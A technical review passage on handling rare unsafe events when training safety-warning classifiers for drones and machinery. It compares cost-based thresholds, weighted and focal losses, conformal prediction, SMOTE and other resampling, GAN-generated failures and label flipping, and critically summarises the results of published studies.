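Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, works out which threshold minimises cost when the two errors are not equally bad. Suppose a false alarm costs *a*, a missed failure costs *m*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a window is unsafe with probability *p*, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and silence has an expected cost of *pm*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*a* ≤ *pm*, which rearranges to

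*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *m*).

The alarm threshold is a probability of one half when false alarms and missed failures have equal costs, but it falls to 1/101, or just under 1%, when a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a missed failure a cost of 100. For a window with a 2% chance of being unsafe, the expected cost is then 2 with no alarm and 0.98 with one, so the monitor should warn even though the alarm will probably be false. If 0.1% of windows are unsafe, only those at least about ten times as likely to be unsafe as the average would trigger an alarm.

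A correct alarm usually costs something too, such as an interrupted flight. In that case *m* should be the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct alarm, since that is what the alarm saves. Estimating *m* is easier for machinery than for injuries. The truck maker Scania, for example, published costs for missed and needless repairs along with its failure data. The same two costs also determine a break-even false-alarm rate, above which a monitor costs more than it saves.

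The formula only works if the scores are accurate probabilities. Otherwise an engineer can search held-out data for the threshold with the lowest misclassification cost. Sheng and Ling compared the two approaches in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), using decision trees on 12 small datasets with cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1. The search gave a lower cost on nine datasets and tied on one. Sheng and Ling warn against choosing the threshold from the classifier's scores on its own training examples, because that threshold may not suit new data. If a safety monitor's held-out data contain only ten unsafe events, one unusual event can move the chosen threshold a long way.

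A model's predicted probabilities also become wrong when unsafe states become more or less common. Elkan gives a correction, which assumes that safe and unsafe windows each look the same as before. In odds form, it multiplies each window's odds of being unsafe by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. In the drone data of Ayotunde and colleagues, the ratio of safe to unsafe windows fell from 76:1 in training to 13:1 in testing, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 5.8. A predicted probability of 5% would become about 24%.

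### Weighting the loss

Instead of lowering the threshold, an engineer can make unsafe windows count for more during training. For a window with label *y* (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) and score *q*, the weighted cross-entropy is

loss = −*wy* log *q* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*).

A weight *w* of 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With a weight of 100, each unsafe window counts as much as 100 copies of itself.

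To see what the weight does to the scores, take all the windows that look alike to the monitor, and suppose a share *p* of them is unsafe. Their average loss is −*wp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), so the best score is

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

In other words, the weight multiplies the odds by *w*. The score reaches 0.5 when *wp* = 1 − *p*, which means *p* = 1/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 100 that is 1/101, the same threshold as before. In the ideal case, then, training with a weight of *m*/*a* and warning at 0.5 produces the same alarms as ordinary training with the cost-based threshold. Elkan proves the corresponding result for discarding data: keeping all the unsafe examples and a random share *a*/*m* of the safe ones also has this effect. (SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples, changes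 the data in a way this result doesn't cover.)

Many programs offer a "balanced" setting that makes *w* equal to the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. For the drone training data, *w* would be 76, which puts the effective threshold at 1/77, or 1.3%. This equals the prevalence, so a balanced monitor warns whenever a window is more dangerous than average. It also treats a miss as 76 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not that ratio is appropriate.

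Weighting the loss makes the scores poorly calibrated. In this example, a score of 0.5 means a 1.3% chance of danger, so an operator who reads it as a 50% chance will greatly overestimate the risk. If training used a known weight *w* on dangerous cases, the formula *p* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*)) recovers the probability *p* from the score *q* in the ideal case. This correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same.

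A Probabl tutorial shows the same effect by discarding negatives until there are seven positives for every ten negatives. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 then rises from zero to 50%, while precision is 6% and accuracy drops to 79%. The model's coefficients for the five inputs hardly change. The main change is to the constant term, which raises every score. Recalibrating the probabilities returns recall at that threshold to zero. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) found similar results on real data from one application, where resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on a single ROC curve.

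### When weighting does more than move the threshold

The equivalence depends on plentiful data, a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. If the model is too simple, the weight can change what it learns.

Suppose a monitor can use only one of two warning signs, and 100 of 100,000 windows are unsafe. Hard braking appears in 100 windows, 60 of them unsafe. A cluttered scene appears in 3,000 windows, 95 of them unsafe. Total cross-entropy is 420 for braking and 476 for clutter, so ordinary training selects braking. The monitor then misses 40 unsafe windows, and no threshold will catch them unless it warns all the time. With a weight of 100 on unsafe windows, clutter has the lower loss, about 9,900 against 17,200. The clutter monitor misses only five unsafe windows but raises 2,905 false alarms. If one miss counts as much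 as 100 false alarms, the errors total 3,405 for the clutter monitor and 4,040 for the braking monitor, so weighting achieves a lower total than changing the braking monitor's threshold could.

With limited data the advantage is less predictable. A large weight makes a few unsafe examples dominate training, including any with wrong labels or odd features. In Sheng and Ling's tests, weighting beat the theoretical threshold on seven datasets and lost on five. The searched threshold beat weighting on seven, tied on two and lost on three. The tests used decision trees on datasets with mostly mild imbalances, so the results provide little evidence about neural networks at 76:1, but they give no reason to expect weighting to do better in general.

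If a large neural network can fit every training window almost perfectly, its loss is close to zero under any class weights, so the weights may have little effect on the final boundary between safe and unsafe. Several newer losses are designed to address this or other weaknesses of a fixed class weight.

### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were working on programs that check about 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them empty. Each empty location adds only a small loss once the program classifies it confidently, but together they swamp the few that contain objects. Let *r* be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Focal loss is

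loss = −(1 − *r*)^*γ* log *r*.

The extra factor shrinks the loss for examples the model already gets right. With *γ* = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example with *r* = 0.9 has a hundredth of its ordinary loss. If there are 76 safe windows with *r* = 0.9 and one unsafe window with *r* = 0.1, the unsafe window contributes 22% of the total loss under ordinary cross-entropy and 96% under focal loss.

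Focal loss alone doesn't fix a monitor that never raises an alarm. Minimizing the expected loss with *γ* = 2 turns a true probability of 1% into a score of about 0.15, and 10% into about 0.31, but no probability below 50% gets a score above 0.5. The monitor still needs a lower threshold or a class weight, and Lin and colleagues used a class weight in their own experiments. Focal loss also puts the most weight on examples the model gets wrong, which may include mislabeled data. This is a serious drawback for robot recordings labeled only by how the whole run ended.

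### Weights by effective number

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, start from the idea that the thousandth example of a class teaches a model less than the tenth, because it is more likely to resemble one already seen. They assume that a class contains *N* distinct prototypes, and that each new example either duplicates earlier ones or is entirely new. The expected number of distinct examples among *n* is then (1 − *β*^*n*) / (1 − *β*), where *β* = (*N* − 1)/*N*. Each class gets a weight proportional to the inverse,

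(1 − *β*) / (1 − *β*^*n*).

When *β* is 0, all classes have equal weight. As *β* approaches 1, the weights approach the inverse of the class sizes. Cui and colleagues say this inverse weighting often works poorly on large, very uneven datasets.

The choice of *β* matters more than its narrow range suggests. The table uses 300 unsafe and 22,800 safe windows, a ratio of 76:1.

| *β* | Effective unsafe examples | Effective safe examples | Weight on unsafe relative to safe |
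|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.999 | 259 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 0.9999 | 296 | 8,977 | 30 |
| approaching 1 | 300 | 22,800 | 76 |

With *β* = 0.99, no class can have an effective size above 100. Once both classes have several hundred examples, both effective sizes are close to that limit, so the class weights are almost equal and the loss is practically unweighted. A lack of improvement at this setting therefore doesn't show whether weighting helps.

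The assumption that examples repeat suits sensor data, where neighbouring windows are often nearly identical. Using the same *N* for both classes is harder to defend, because safe operation probably takes many more forms than the failures in a small dataset. Cui and colleagues use one value because *N* is difficult to estimate for each class.

### Margins and logit adjustment

Label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, addresses networks that fit all their training data. Cao, Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2019. A network can classify every training window correctly and still draw its boundary so close to the few unsafe ones that new unsafe windows fall on the wrong side. LDAM therefore demands a wider margin around the rarer class. Write *z* for the network's raw score for the correct class, *z*′ for its score for the other class, and *n* for the number of training examples in the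 correct class. The loss is

loss = −log [e^(*z* − Δ) / (e^(*z* − Δ) + e^*z*′)], with Δ = *C* / *n*^(1/4).

The constant *C* sets the overall size of the margins. The fourth root comes from minimising a bound on a two-class model's error on new data. With 76 safe examples for every unsafe one, the unsafe class gets a margin about three times as wide as the safe class. Cao, Wei and colleagues combine these margins with class weights applied only late in training, after the network has learned general features from all the data.

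Logit adjustment, from Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), changes the raw scores by an amount that depends on how common each class is. If class *k* makes up a share *π*ₖ of the training data and has raw score *z*ₖ, the loss for a window of class *y* is

loss = −log [e^(*z*ᵧ + *τ* log *π*ᵧ) / Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ + *τ* log *π*ₖ)].

With *τ* = 1 and a ratio of 76:1, training adds log 76, or about 4.3, to the safe class's score relative to the unsafe class's. To compensate, the network has to give the unsafe class a much higher raw score on unsafe windows. In operation, the monitor compares the raw scores without this addition. An engineer can also train normally and subtract *τ* log *π*ₖ from each class's score afterwards. For two classes, this is equivalent to changing the threshold. With *τ* = 1, the monitor warns when the predicted probability of danger exceeds the prevalence, as it does with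 the balanced weight in the ideal case.

Maximising balanced accuracy is the right goal only if the ratio of the cost of a miss (*m*) to the cost of a false alarm (*a*) equals the ratio of safe windows to unsafe ones. An engineer who knows the costs can instead add log(*m*/*a*) to the log-odds of an ordinary model, which is equivalent to using Elkan's threshold.

### A benchmark that scores models by cost

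*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) compares eight models by the money they would save a factory. It uses a synthetic dataset of 10,000 machine tools, with readings such as temperature, torque and tool wear. About 3.3% of the machines fail. A missed failure costs $25,000, a caught one costs $5,000 for a planned repair, and a false alarm costs $500. The results are averages over five random splits, each with 8,000 machines for training and 2,000 for testing, including 66 that fail.

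The accuracies below follow from the published counts of errors.

| Model | Missed failures | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2 | 207 | 89.6% | $481,500 |
| LightGBM | 6 | 138 | 92.8% | $510,900 |
| AdaBoost | 3 | 275 | 86.1% | $531,500 |
| Bayesian causal model | 6 | 193 | 90.1% | $554,900 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 229 | 88.3% | $576,900 |
| Logistic regression, balanced weights | 15 | 333 | 82.6% | $796,600 |
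| Logistic regression, cost-tuned threshold | 11 | 502 | 74.4% | $813,000 |
| Never warns | 66 | 0 | 96.7% | $1,650,000 |

A model that never warns ranks first on accuracy and last on cost, so a factory choosing by accuracy would have picked the worst option. Among the seven models that do warn, accuracy is a passable guide to cost here, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two rankings. Including the model that never warns cuts the correlation to 0.17.

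The models' cost ranking depends on the dollar figures. Dhande and colleagues describe the costs as 50 to 1, since a missed failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm costs $500. But a caught failure still costs $5,000, so catching one saves $20,000 and the effective ratio is 40 to 1. Elkan's formula then gives an alarm threshold of 1/41, or a 2.4% probability of failure. The random forest has a lower total cost than LightGBM because it catches about three more failures, which saves more than its 69 additional false alarms cost. If each model's alarms stayed the same, LightGBM would be cheaper if a miss cost less than about $16,000.

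Dhande and colleagues conclude that tuning models for cost works much better than tuning them for accuracy. The benchmark doesn't really test this, because it doesn't include the same random forest or LightGBM model at an ordinary threshold of 0.5. In the one direct comparison, between the two logistic regressions, the cost-tuned version has the higher cost. It also has the higher cost on the training data. That should be impossible if the two models are otherwise the same, as the paper describes them, because the tuning searched thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for the lowest training cost and could have kept 0.5. Dhande and colleagues work for Causify AI, a company that develops causal models, but their causal model ranked only fourth on cost.

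### Setting the threshold from past failures

A team that can't agree on what a miss costs may still be able to agree on how many misses it will tolerate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into guarantees, sets the threshold on that basis. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

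1. Run the monitor on *n* past unsafe events that played no part in its training, and record its score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, *ε*.
3. Calculate *ε*(*n* + 1) and round down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*th lowest of the recorded scores, and warn at or above it.

If the next unsafe event resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the event only if its score is among the lowest *k*, which has a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is no more than *ε*. With 59 past events and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the third-lowest score. With 19 events, it is the lowest. With fewer than 19, *k* is zero and the monitor must warn constantly to keep the guarantee. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 events. To reduce false alarms, Luo and colleagues recommend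 about 1.5 times the minimum number of events, or roughly 30 for a limit of 5%.

These numbers are small compared with the 59 events, all detected, needed to show with 95% confidence that a fixed monitor misses no more than 5%. The conformal guarantee needs fewer events because it is weaker and holds only on average over the sets of past events the engineer might have collected. With 19 events, there is a 14% chance that the engineer's threshold will miss more than 10% of future events. Luo and colleagues add that misses may come in clusters. This matters little to a driver who will face at most one dangerous situation, but a company with a large fleet could see many failures at once.

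The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, which depend on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe. In a test on recorded city driving, Luo and colleagues used 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set a warning for vehicles that would come too close. The miss rate stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In a test with simulated robot grasps, a 5% limit on the miss rate gave an 11% false-alarm rate, and a 10% limit gave 4%. When they replaced the grasping scores with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the monitor raised alarms on at least 90% of good grasps. Because the threshold depends only on unsafe examples, a change in prevalence doesn't break the guarantee, though it changes precision.

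*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cases where nobody can write down what counts as unsafe. A person watches simulated drone flights and stops any that look dangerous. The monitor stores the drone's state at each stop and later warns when the drone gets too close to one of those states, after allowing for how close it is to known safe ones. The method uses the same unsafe examples to build the monitor and set its threshold. With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. Of the standard classifiers that Feldman and colleagues trained on the same flights, with and without balanced weights, only a random forest with balanced weights did as well as their method.

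The limit on the miss rate depends on future unsafe events resembling past ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a simulated drone that could start on either side of a room with pillars. When the 25 recorded collisions all came from flights that started on one side, the miss rate rose well above the 5% limit as more test flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the recorded collisions came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% however the test flights were divided, so the records must include each type of failure, though it can be uncommon.

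Acting on the warnings can also violate the assumption. In another simulation, Feldman and colleagues programmed the drone's controller to avoid states that the monitor classified as unsafe. Collisions fell only from 52% of flights to 32%, and the rest clustered at the corners of obstacles, in places the monitor had not marked as unsafe. Another version of the controller flew normally until there was a warning, then steered towards a previously recorded safe flight. It cut collisions to 14%.

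## Experiments with resampling and relabelling

Resampling changes the mix of training examples without changing the loss or the threshold. A dataset might have 22,800 safe windows and 300 unsafe ones, a ratio of 76:1. Random undersampling keeps all 300 unsafe windows and a random 300 of the safe ones, and discards the other 22,500. Random oversampling keeps every window and copies unsafe ones at random until there are 22,800 unsafe windows. Each unsafe window then appears 76 times on average, which has nearly the same effect as giving unsafe windows a weight of 76 in the loss.

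### How SMOTE creates new examples

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds new unsafe examples instead of copying existing ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced it in *SMOTE* (2002). One of the datasets that motivated the method came from mammography. On that dataset, a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the more common class would have been 97.68% accurate.

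The method has four steps:

1. Pick an unsafe example, **x**ᵢ.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other unsafe examples, usually five, and choose one of them at random, **x**ⱼ.
3. Draw a random number *λ* between 0 and 1.
4. Add a new example at **x**ᵢ + *λ*(**x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ) and label it unsafe.

Suppose two numbers describe each window, the drone's distance from the nearest obstacle and its speed. One unsafe window has 1.2 metres and 3 metres per second, and its neighbour has 0.8 metres and 5 metres per second. Combining them gives a synthetic window that a drone could have flown. If *λ* is 0.25, its distance is 1.2 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 1.2) = 1.1 metres and its speed is 3 + 0.25 × (5 − 3) = 3.5 metres per second.

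SMOTE ignores the safe examples when it places a new unsafe one. If safe windows lie between two unsafe ones, it will put unsafe labels among them. Many variants try to prevent this or to put the new examples where they will be more useful. For example, SVM-SMOTE places them near the boundary between the classes, and ADASYN adds more of them where prediction is harder. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined 37 such methods and found that they all vary the same six choices: which examples to start from, how many new ones to make from each, which neighbour to use, where to put the new point, what to delete afterwards, and whether to run once or repeatedly during training.

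### Interpolating whole windows

Interpolation is riskier when each example is a sequence. The drone windows described earlier contain 25 readings of position and heading, so SMOTE would average two flight paths, reading by reading. If one drone swerves two metres to the left of a pillar and another swerves two metres to the right, the path halfway between them goes through the pillar. Averaging can also reverse a heading, because 350° and 10° both point almost due north but their average is 180°, or due south. If one drone brakes sharply at the fifth reading and the other at the fifteenth, the averaged path shows gentler braking at both readings.

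Averaging two windows preserves linear physical relationships, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, but it can break nonlinear ones, such as the relationship between heading and direction of travel. Choosing a near neighbour reduces these problems, but when there are few unsafe windows, even the nearest may show a quite different manoeuvre.

T-SMOTE, which Zhao, Luo and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids mixing different recordings. It starts from an unsafe window and slides it back through the same recording, one time step at a time, until the window is close to the boundary with the safe class. It then interpolates between windows that are one step apart. In the drone data, one step is about a tenth of a second, so the interpolated positions are close to the drone's real path. The drawback is that T-SMOTE may label an earlier window unsafe when it is safe under the drone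 rule, because the drone hadn't yet come within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Such labels might suit a monitor that predicts danger, but they would be wrong for one that detects it.

### Resampling against a tuned threshold

Resampling usually raises recall at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold without resampling also raises it. A fair test therefore has to compare a resampled model with a model trained without resampling that has a tuned threshold.

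Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, made this comparison on 73 datasets. They began with 128 and removed 48 on which an untreated model was almost perfect and seven that caused technical problems. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing settings and thresholds, and 20% for testing, and repeated each experiment seven times with different splits. The seven classifiers included three modern programs (LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost) that combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

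The table gives the mean F1 for four of the treatments.

| Classifier | Untreated, threshold 0.5 | Random copies, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | Untreated, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.475 | 0.483 | not possible |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.467 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.488 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
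| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

At a fixed threshold, SMOTE improves every classifier. It raises CatBoost's F1 from 0.444 to 0.529, but tuning the threshold without any synthetic data gives 0.532. Simply copying the rare examples does nearly as well as SMOTE throughout. The support vector machine has no tuned result because the version tested gave only a yes or no, with no probability.

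The small neural network is the exception, which matters because many safety monitors are neural networks. SMOTE raised its F1 to 0.411, compared with 0.303 from a tuned threshold. It also raised the network's AUROC from 0.673 to 0.804, so the network evidently learned to rank examples better. But it was a weak model with a single hidden layer, and even with SMOTE it did worse than an untreated CatBoost model at a threshold of 0.5. The results provide little evidence about whether a larger network that reads sensor sequences would benefit from SMOTE.

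Elor and Averbuch-Elor also show that choosing SMOTE's settings on the test data can make it look better than it is. These settings include the number of neighbours and the final ratio of the classes. When they picked the settings that gave the best test results, a practice they found in earlier work, SMOTE and its variants clearly improved all seven classifiers. When they picked the settings on separate data, the gain in AUROC disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost.

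A more basic mistake is to resample before splitting the data. SMOTE can then create a training example between a training example and a test example, so the classifier trains on information from the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 published applications, that 37% of applications contain this mistake. Sensor windows are especially vulnerable because neighbouring windows from one near-collision can be almost identical.

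New variants also do much better when their inventors test them. Intharah and colleagues collected 1,511 published comparisons with SMOTE. The proposed methods won 79% of those that had a winner, but independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong classifiers and tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues conclude that a new variant for tabular data, in which each example is a row of separate features, should now count as a contribution only if it beats class weighting and a tuned threshold with a strong classifier.

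### Damage to predicted probabilities

Resampling the classes to equal numbers makes a classifier overestimate the probability of the rare class in operation, as a weighted loss does. Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE in simulations with logistic regression. All three made models greatly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. None improved the ranking of patients, and moving the threshold of an untreated model produced the same balance between recall and false alarms. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods. Untreated models were always at least as well calibrated as resampled ones, and recalibrating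 the resampled models didn't fully correct their probabilities.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this held for real patients. They retrained published risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 people, changing only the mix of classes in the training data. Several of the tasks resemble a safety monitor's. One model predicts whether an intensive-care patient's next blood-sugar reading will be dangerously low, which happens in 1.85% of cases. Another predicts death within 48 hours, updating its estimate daily.

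Resampling to a 1:1 ratio hardly changed AUROC, with median changes of −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Calibration usually got worse. Andersen and colleagues measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower scores are better. For an XGBoost model for detecting undiagnosed diabetes, the score rose from 0.027 to 0.043 with SMOTE, 0.162 with random oversampling and 0.184 with undersampling. About 4% of people in that dataset had the disease. If the test data had the same prevalence, a model that gave everyone a 4% risk would score about 0.038, better than all three resampled models.

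The blood-sugar model was a partial exception. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but lowered its AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. These changes suggest better ranking among lower-risk patients and worse ranking at the highest predicted risks, where a monitor with few false alarms would operate. The model trained without resampling was a poor reference for calibration, though, because its predictions were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.11 instead of the ideal 1.

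Andersen and colleagues didn't compare the models at tuned thresholds. They infer from the similar AUROCs that tuning would provide the gains in recall sought from resampling. This is plausible, but two models with the same AUROC can still differ in recall at low false-alarm rates. They also tested only a 1:1 ratio and acknowledge that a milder one might do less damage.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, takes a more favourable view of SMOTE. Liu trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets with class ratios from 1.9:1 to 70:1. To calculate expected calibration error, Liu sorted predictions into ten bins by probability and averaged the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in the bin. The average error was 0.052 for untreated models, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and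 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE also raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, so Liu argues that its benefits usually outweigh the small increase in calibration error.

The worst result came from the 70:1 dataset, which has only 34 positive examples. Undersampling left about 50 examples for training and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set, because a forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the class ratio. The change in ratio alone could explain the increase in error, since balancing the classes multiplies the odds by 70, which turns a probability of 1.4% into one of about 50%.

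Liu repaired SMOTE's probabilities by recalibrating them on real data held back from training. The error fell from 0.061 to 0.021, below that of the untreated models. However, AUROC fell to 0.848 and AUPRC to 0.593, both slightly lower than without SMOTE, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. Liu didn't recalibrate the untreated models, so the experiment doesn't show that SMOTE contributed anything. The simple odds correction that works after undersampling doesn't work after SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what unsafe examples look like as well as how many there are.

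### When resampling might still help

Researchers who recommend resampling and those who warn against it can both be right, because they often measure different things. SMOTE's supporters usually report F1 or recall at a threshold of 0.5, which it nearly always improves. Its critics look at calibration, which it usually worsens, or at AUROC, which it improves little for strong models. Elor and Averbuch-Elor generally advise against resampling but recommend it for weak classifiers, for systems with a fixed threshold, and for people who already know from similar data which settings work.

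The main uncertainty is whether safety monitors count as weak classifiers. A neural network trained on 300 unsafe windows may rank new windows poorly, and no threshold can correct a poor ranking. The large comparisons can't settle this because they used tables of features, not raw sensor sequences. The medical datasets are the closest to sensor sequences, since some of their features summarise hours or days of readings, but the models trained on them were mostly tree ensembles.

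There may also be too few held-out unsafe events to tune a threshold reliably. Resampling to 1:1 and keeping a threshold of 0.5 avoids the tuning, but it fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms in advance, as balanced weights do. An engineer who wants that trade-off can get it with less work by training a model without resampling or weighting and lowering its threshold to the prevalence of unsafe events.

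It therefore makes sense to tune the threshold of a model trained on the original data first, and then check whether resampling improves recall at the same false-alarm rate. If it does, the classifier has learned a better ranking. If resampling only raises F1 at a threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold would probably have helped as much.

### A separate generator for each type of failure

SMOTE can only place new examples on lines between old ones, but a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce more varied examples. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial failures, and a critic scores how closely they resemble real ones. These scores are then used to improve the generator.

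If machines fail in several unrelated ways, a single generator may mostly produce the most common failures, or blends that match none of them. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, therefore trained four generators, one each for overheating, power failure, overstrain and tool wear. They used AI4I 2020, a simulated dataset that matches the one in Dhande and colleagues' cost benchmark. After training the generators, they used another classifier to distinguish artificial failures from real ones, and kept only the artificial ones it classified as real.

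The test set had 1,500 records, 51 of them failures. The table shows the results for a random forest, with counts worked out from the published recall and precision.

| Treatment | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 30 of 51 | 0 | 98.6% | 0.74 | 0.835 |
| Undersampling | 47 of 51 | 171 | 88.3% | 0.35 | 0.724 |
| SMOTE | 40 of 51 | 36 | 96.9% | 0.63 | 0.752 |
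| One generator | 44 of 51 | 45 | 96.5% | 0.63 | 0.825 |
| Four generators | 45 of 51 | 34 | 97.3% | 0.69 | 0.857 |

A model that never warned of a failure would be 96.6% accurate, slightly more than the forest that used one generator and caught 44 failures. Class weights gave the highest accuracy and F1 but missed 21 failures, more than any other treatment. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos prefer the four generators because many factories would accept 34 false alarms to catch 15 more failures. At one point they also say the four generators had the highest F1, but in their results class weights did.

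They didn't try a lower threshold for the class-weighted forest, although it had raised no false alarms and could have accepted some to catch more failures. Its AUPRC of 0.835 gives a rough idea of how many. If the 30 highest-scoring records were all failures, that AUPRC means precision averaged about 60% at the thresholds needed to catch each of the other 21. The four-generator forest had a precision of 57%, so much of its advantage in recall may come from where the threshold happened to fall.

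The remaining advantage, 0.857 against 0.835 in AUPRC, comes from one split of one dataset with 51 failures in the test set. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos also tuned the generators over 100 trials but left SMOTE at its default settings. The four-generator experiment took just over 14 hours, while SMOTE took minutes. Four generators did better than one on every measure in the table. This fits the idea that different failures need different generators, but repeated splits would be needed to confirm it.

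### Relabelling safe examples as unsafe

Relabelling leaves the sensor data alone and deliberately changes some training labels from safe to unsafe. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, choose safe examples that closely resemble unsafe ones. For a two-class monitor, their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and record its score for every safe example.
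2. Subtract the mean of these scores from each one and divide by their standard deviation. The result, *Z*, shows how unusually dangerous a safe example looks.
3. Give each safe example a flip probability of tanh(*Z* − *t*), or zero if this is negative. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and *t* is a cut-off that the engineer chooses.
4. Flip labels at random with these probabilities, and train the final classifier on the result.

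Suppose the safe windows have a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off for *Z* is 2. A safe window with a score of 0.12 has a *Z* of 2, so its label never changes. One with a score of 0.145 has a 46% chance of being relabelled "unsafe", and one with a score of 0.17 has a 76% chance.

Wrong labels can help by offsetting the classifier's tendency to warn too rarely. If windows are truly unsafe with probability *p* and the method flips a share *ρ* of the safe ones, the share labeled unsafe becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 warns when this share exceeds one half, which happens when the true odds of danger exceed 1 − 2*ρ*. With a flip probability of 40%, the odds need only exceed 0.2, so the classifier warns at a true probability of about 17% instead of 50%.

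In the ideal case, relabelling is another way to lower the threshold. The flip probability rises with the first classifier's score, so relabelling doesn't change which windows look most dangerous. Hu and colleagues prove that the threshold with the best F1 is half of that best F1, so if the highest achievable F1 is 0.40, the monitor should warn at a probability of 20%. Flipping 37.5% of the safe windows at that boundary would move the warning point to 20%, but so would setting the threshold to 0.20. Any further benefit must come from how a real classifier learns from limited data, which only an experiment can show.

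Hu and colleagues compared relabelling with six kinds of resampling, including SMOTE, on 32 datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.8:1 to 49.6:1. They tested nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a small neural network on 100 splits of each dataset. Relabelling had the best average rank for F1 with all three classifiers. But weak classifiers of this sort also benefited from SMOTE in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's tests, and the comparison included no untreated model with a tuned threshold. So although the results show that relabelling can beat resampling, they don't show that either is necessary.

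The image experiments are more striking. In one, Hu and colleagues kept only 30 training images of each of the handwritten digits 5, 7 and 9, and about 6,000 of every other digit. Flipping just 65 labels raised accuracy from 89.93% to 94.75%. In another, with ten kinds of object, 94 flips produced 102 more correct identifications of trucks and 80 more of ships, but 26 fewer of airplanes. However, all the classes were equally common in the digit test, so recognising the digits that were rare in training raised accuracy a lot. For a safety monitor, unsafe states would be as rare in operation as in training, and the extra alarms would mostly fall on safe windows.

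On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, relabelling raised accuracy on the rarest kinds from 26% to 35%, but it also raised the calibration error from 5.4% to 9.6%. Hu and colleagues consider this acceptable. They also found that when the cut-off was too low, the small neural network learned from so many wrong labels that it did worse than with no treatment.

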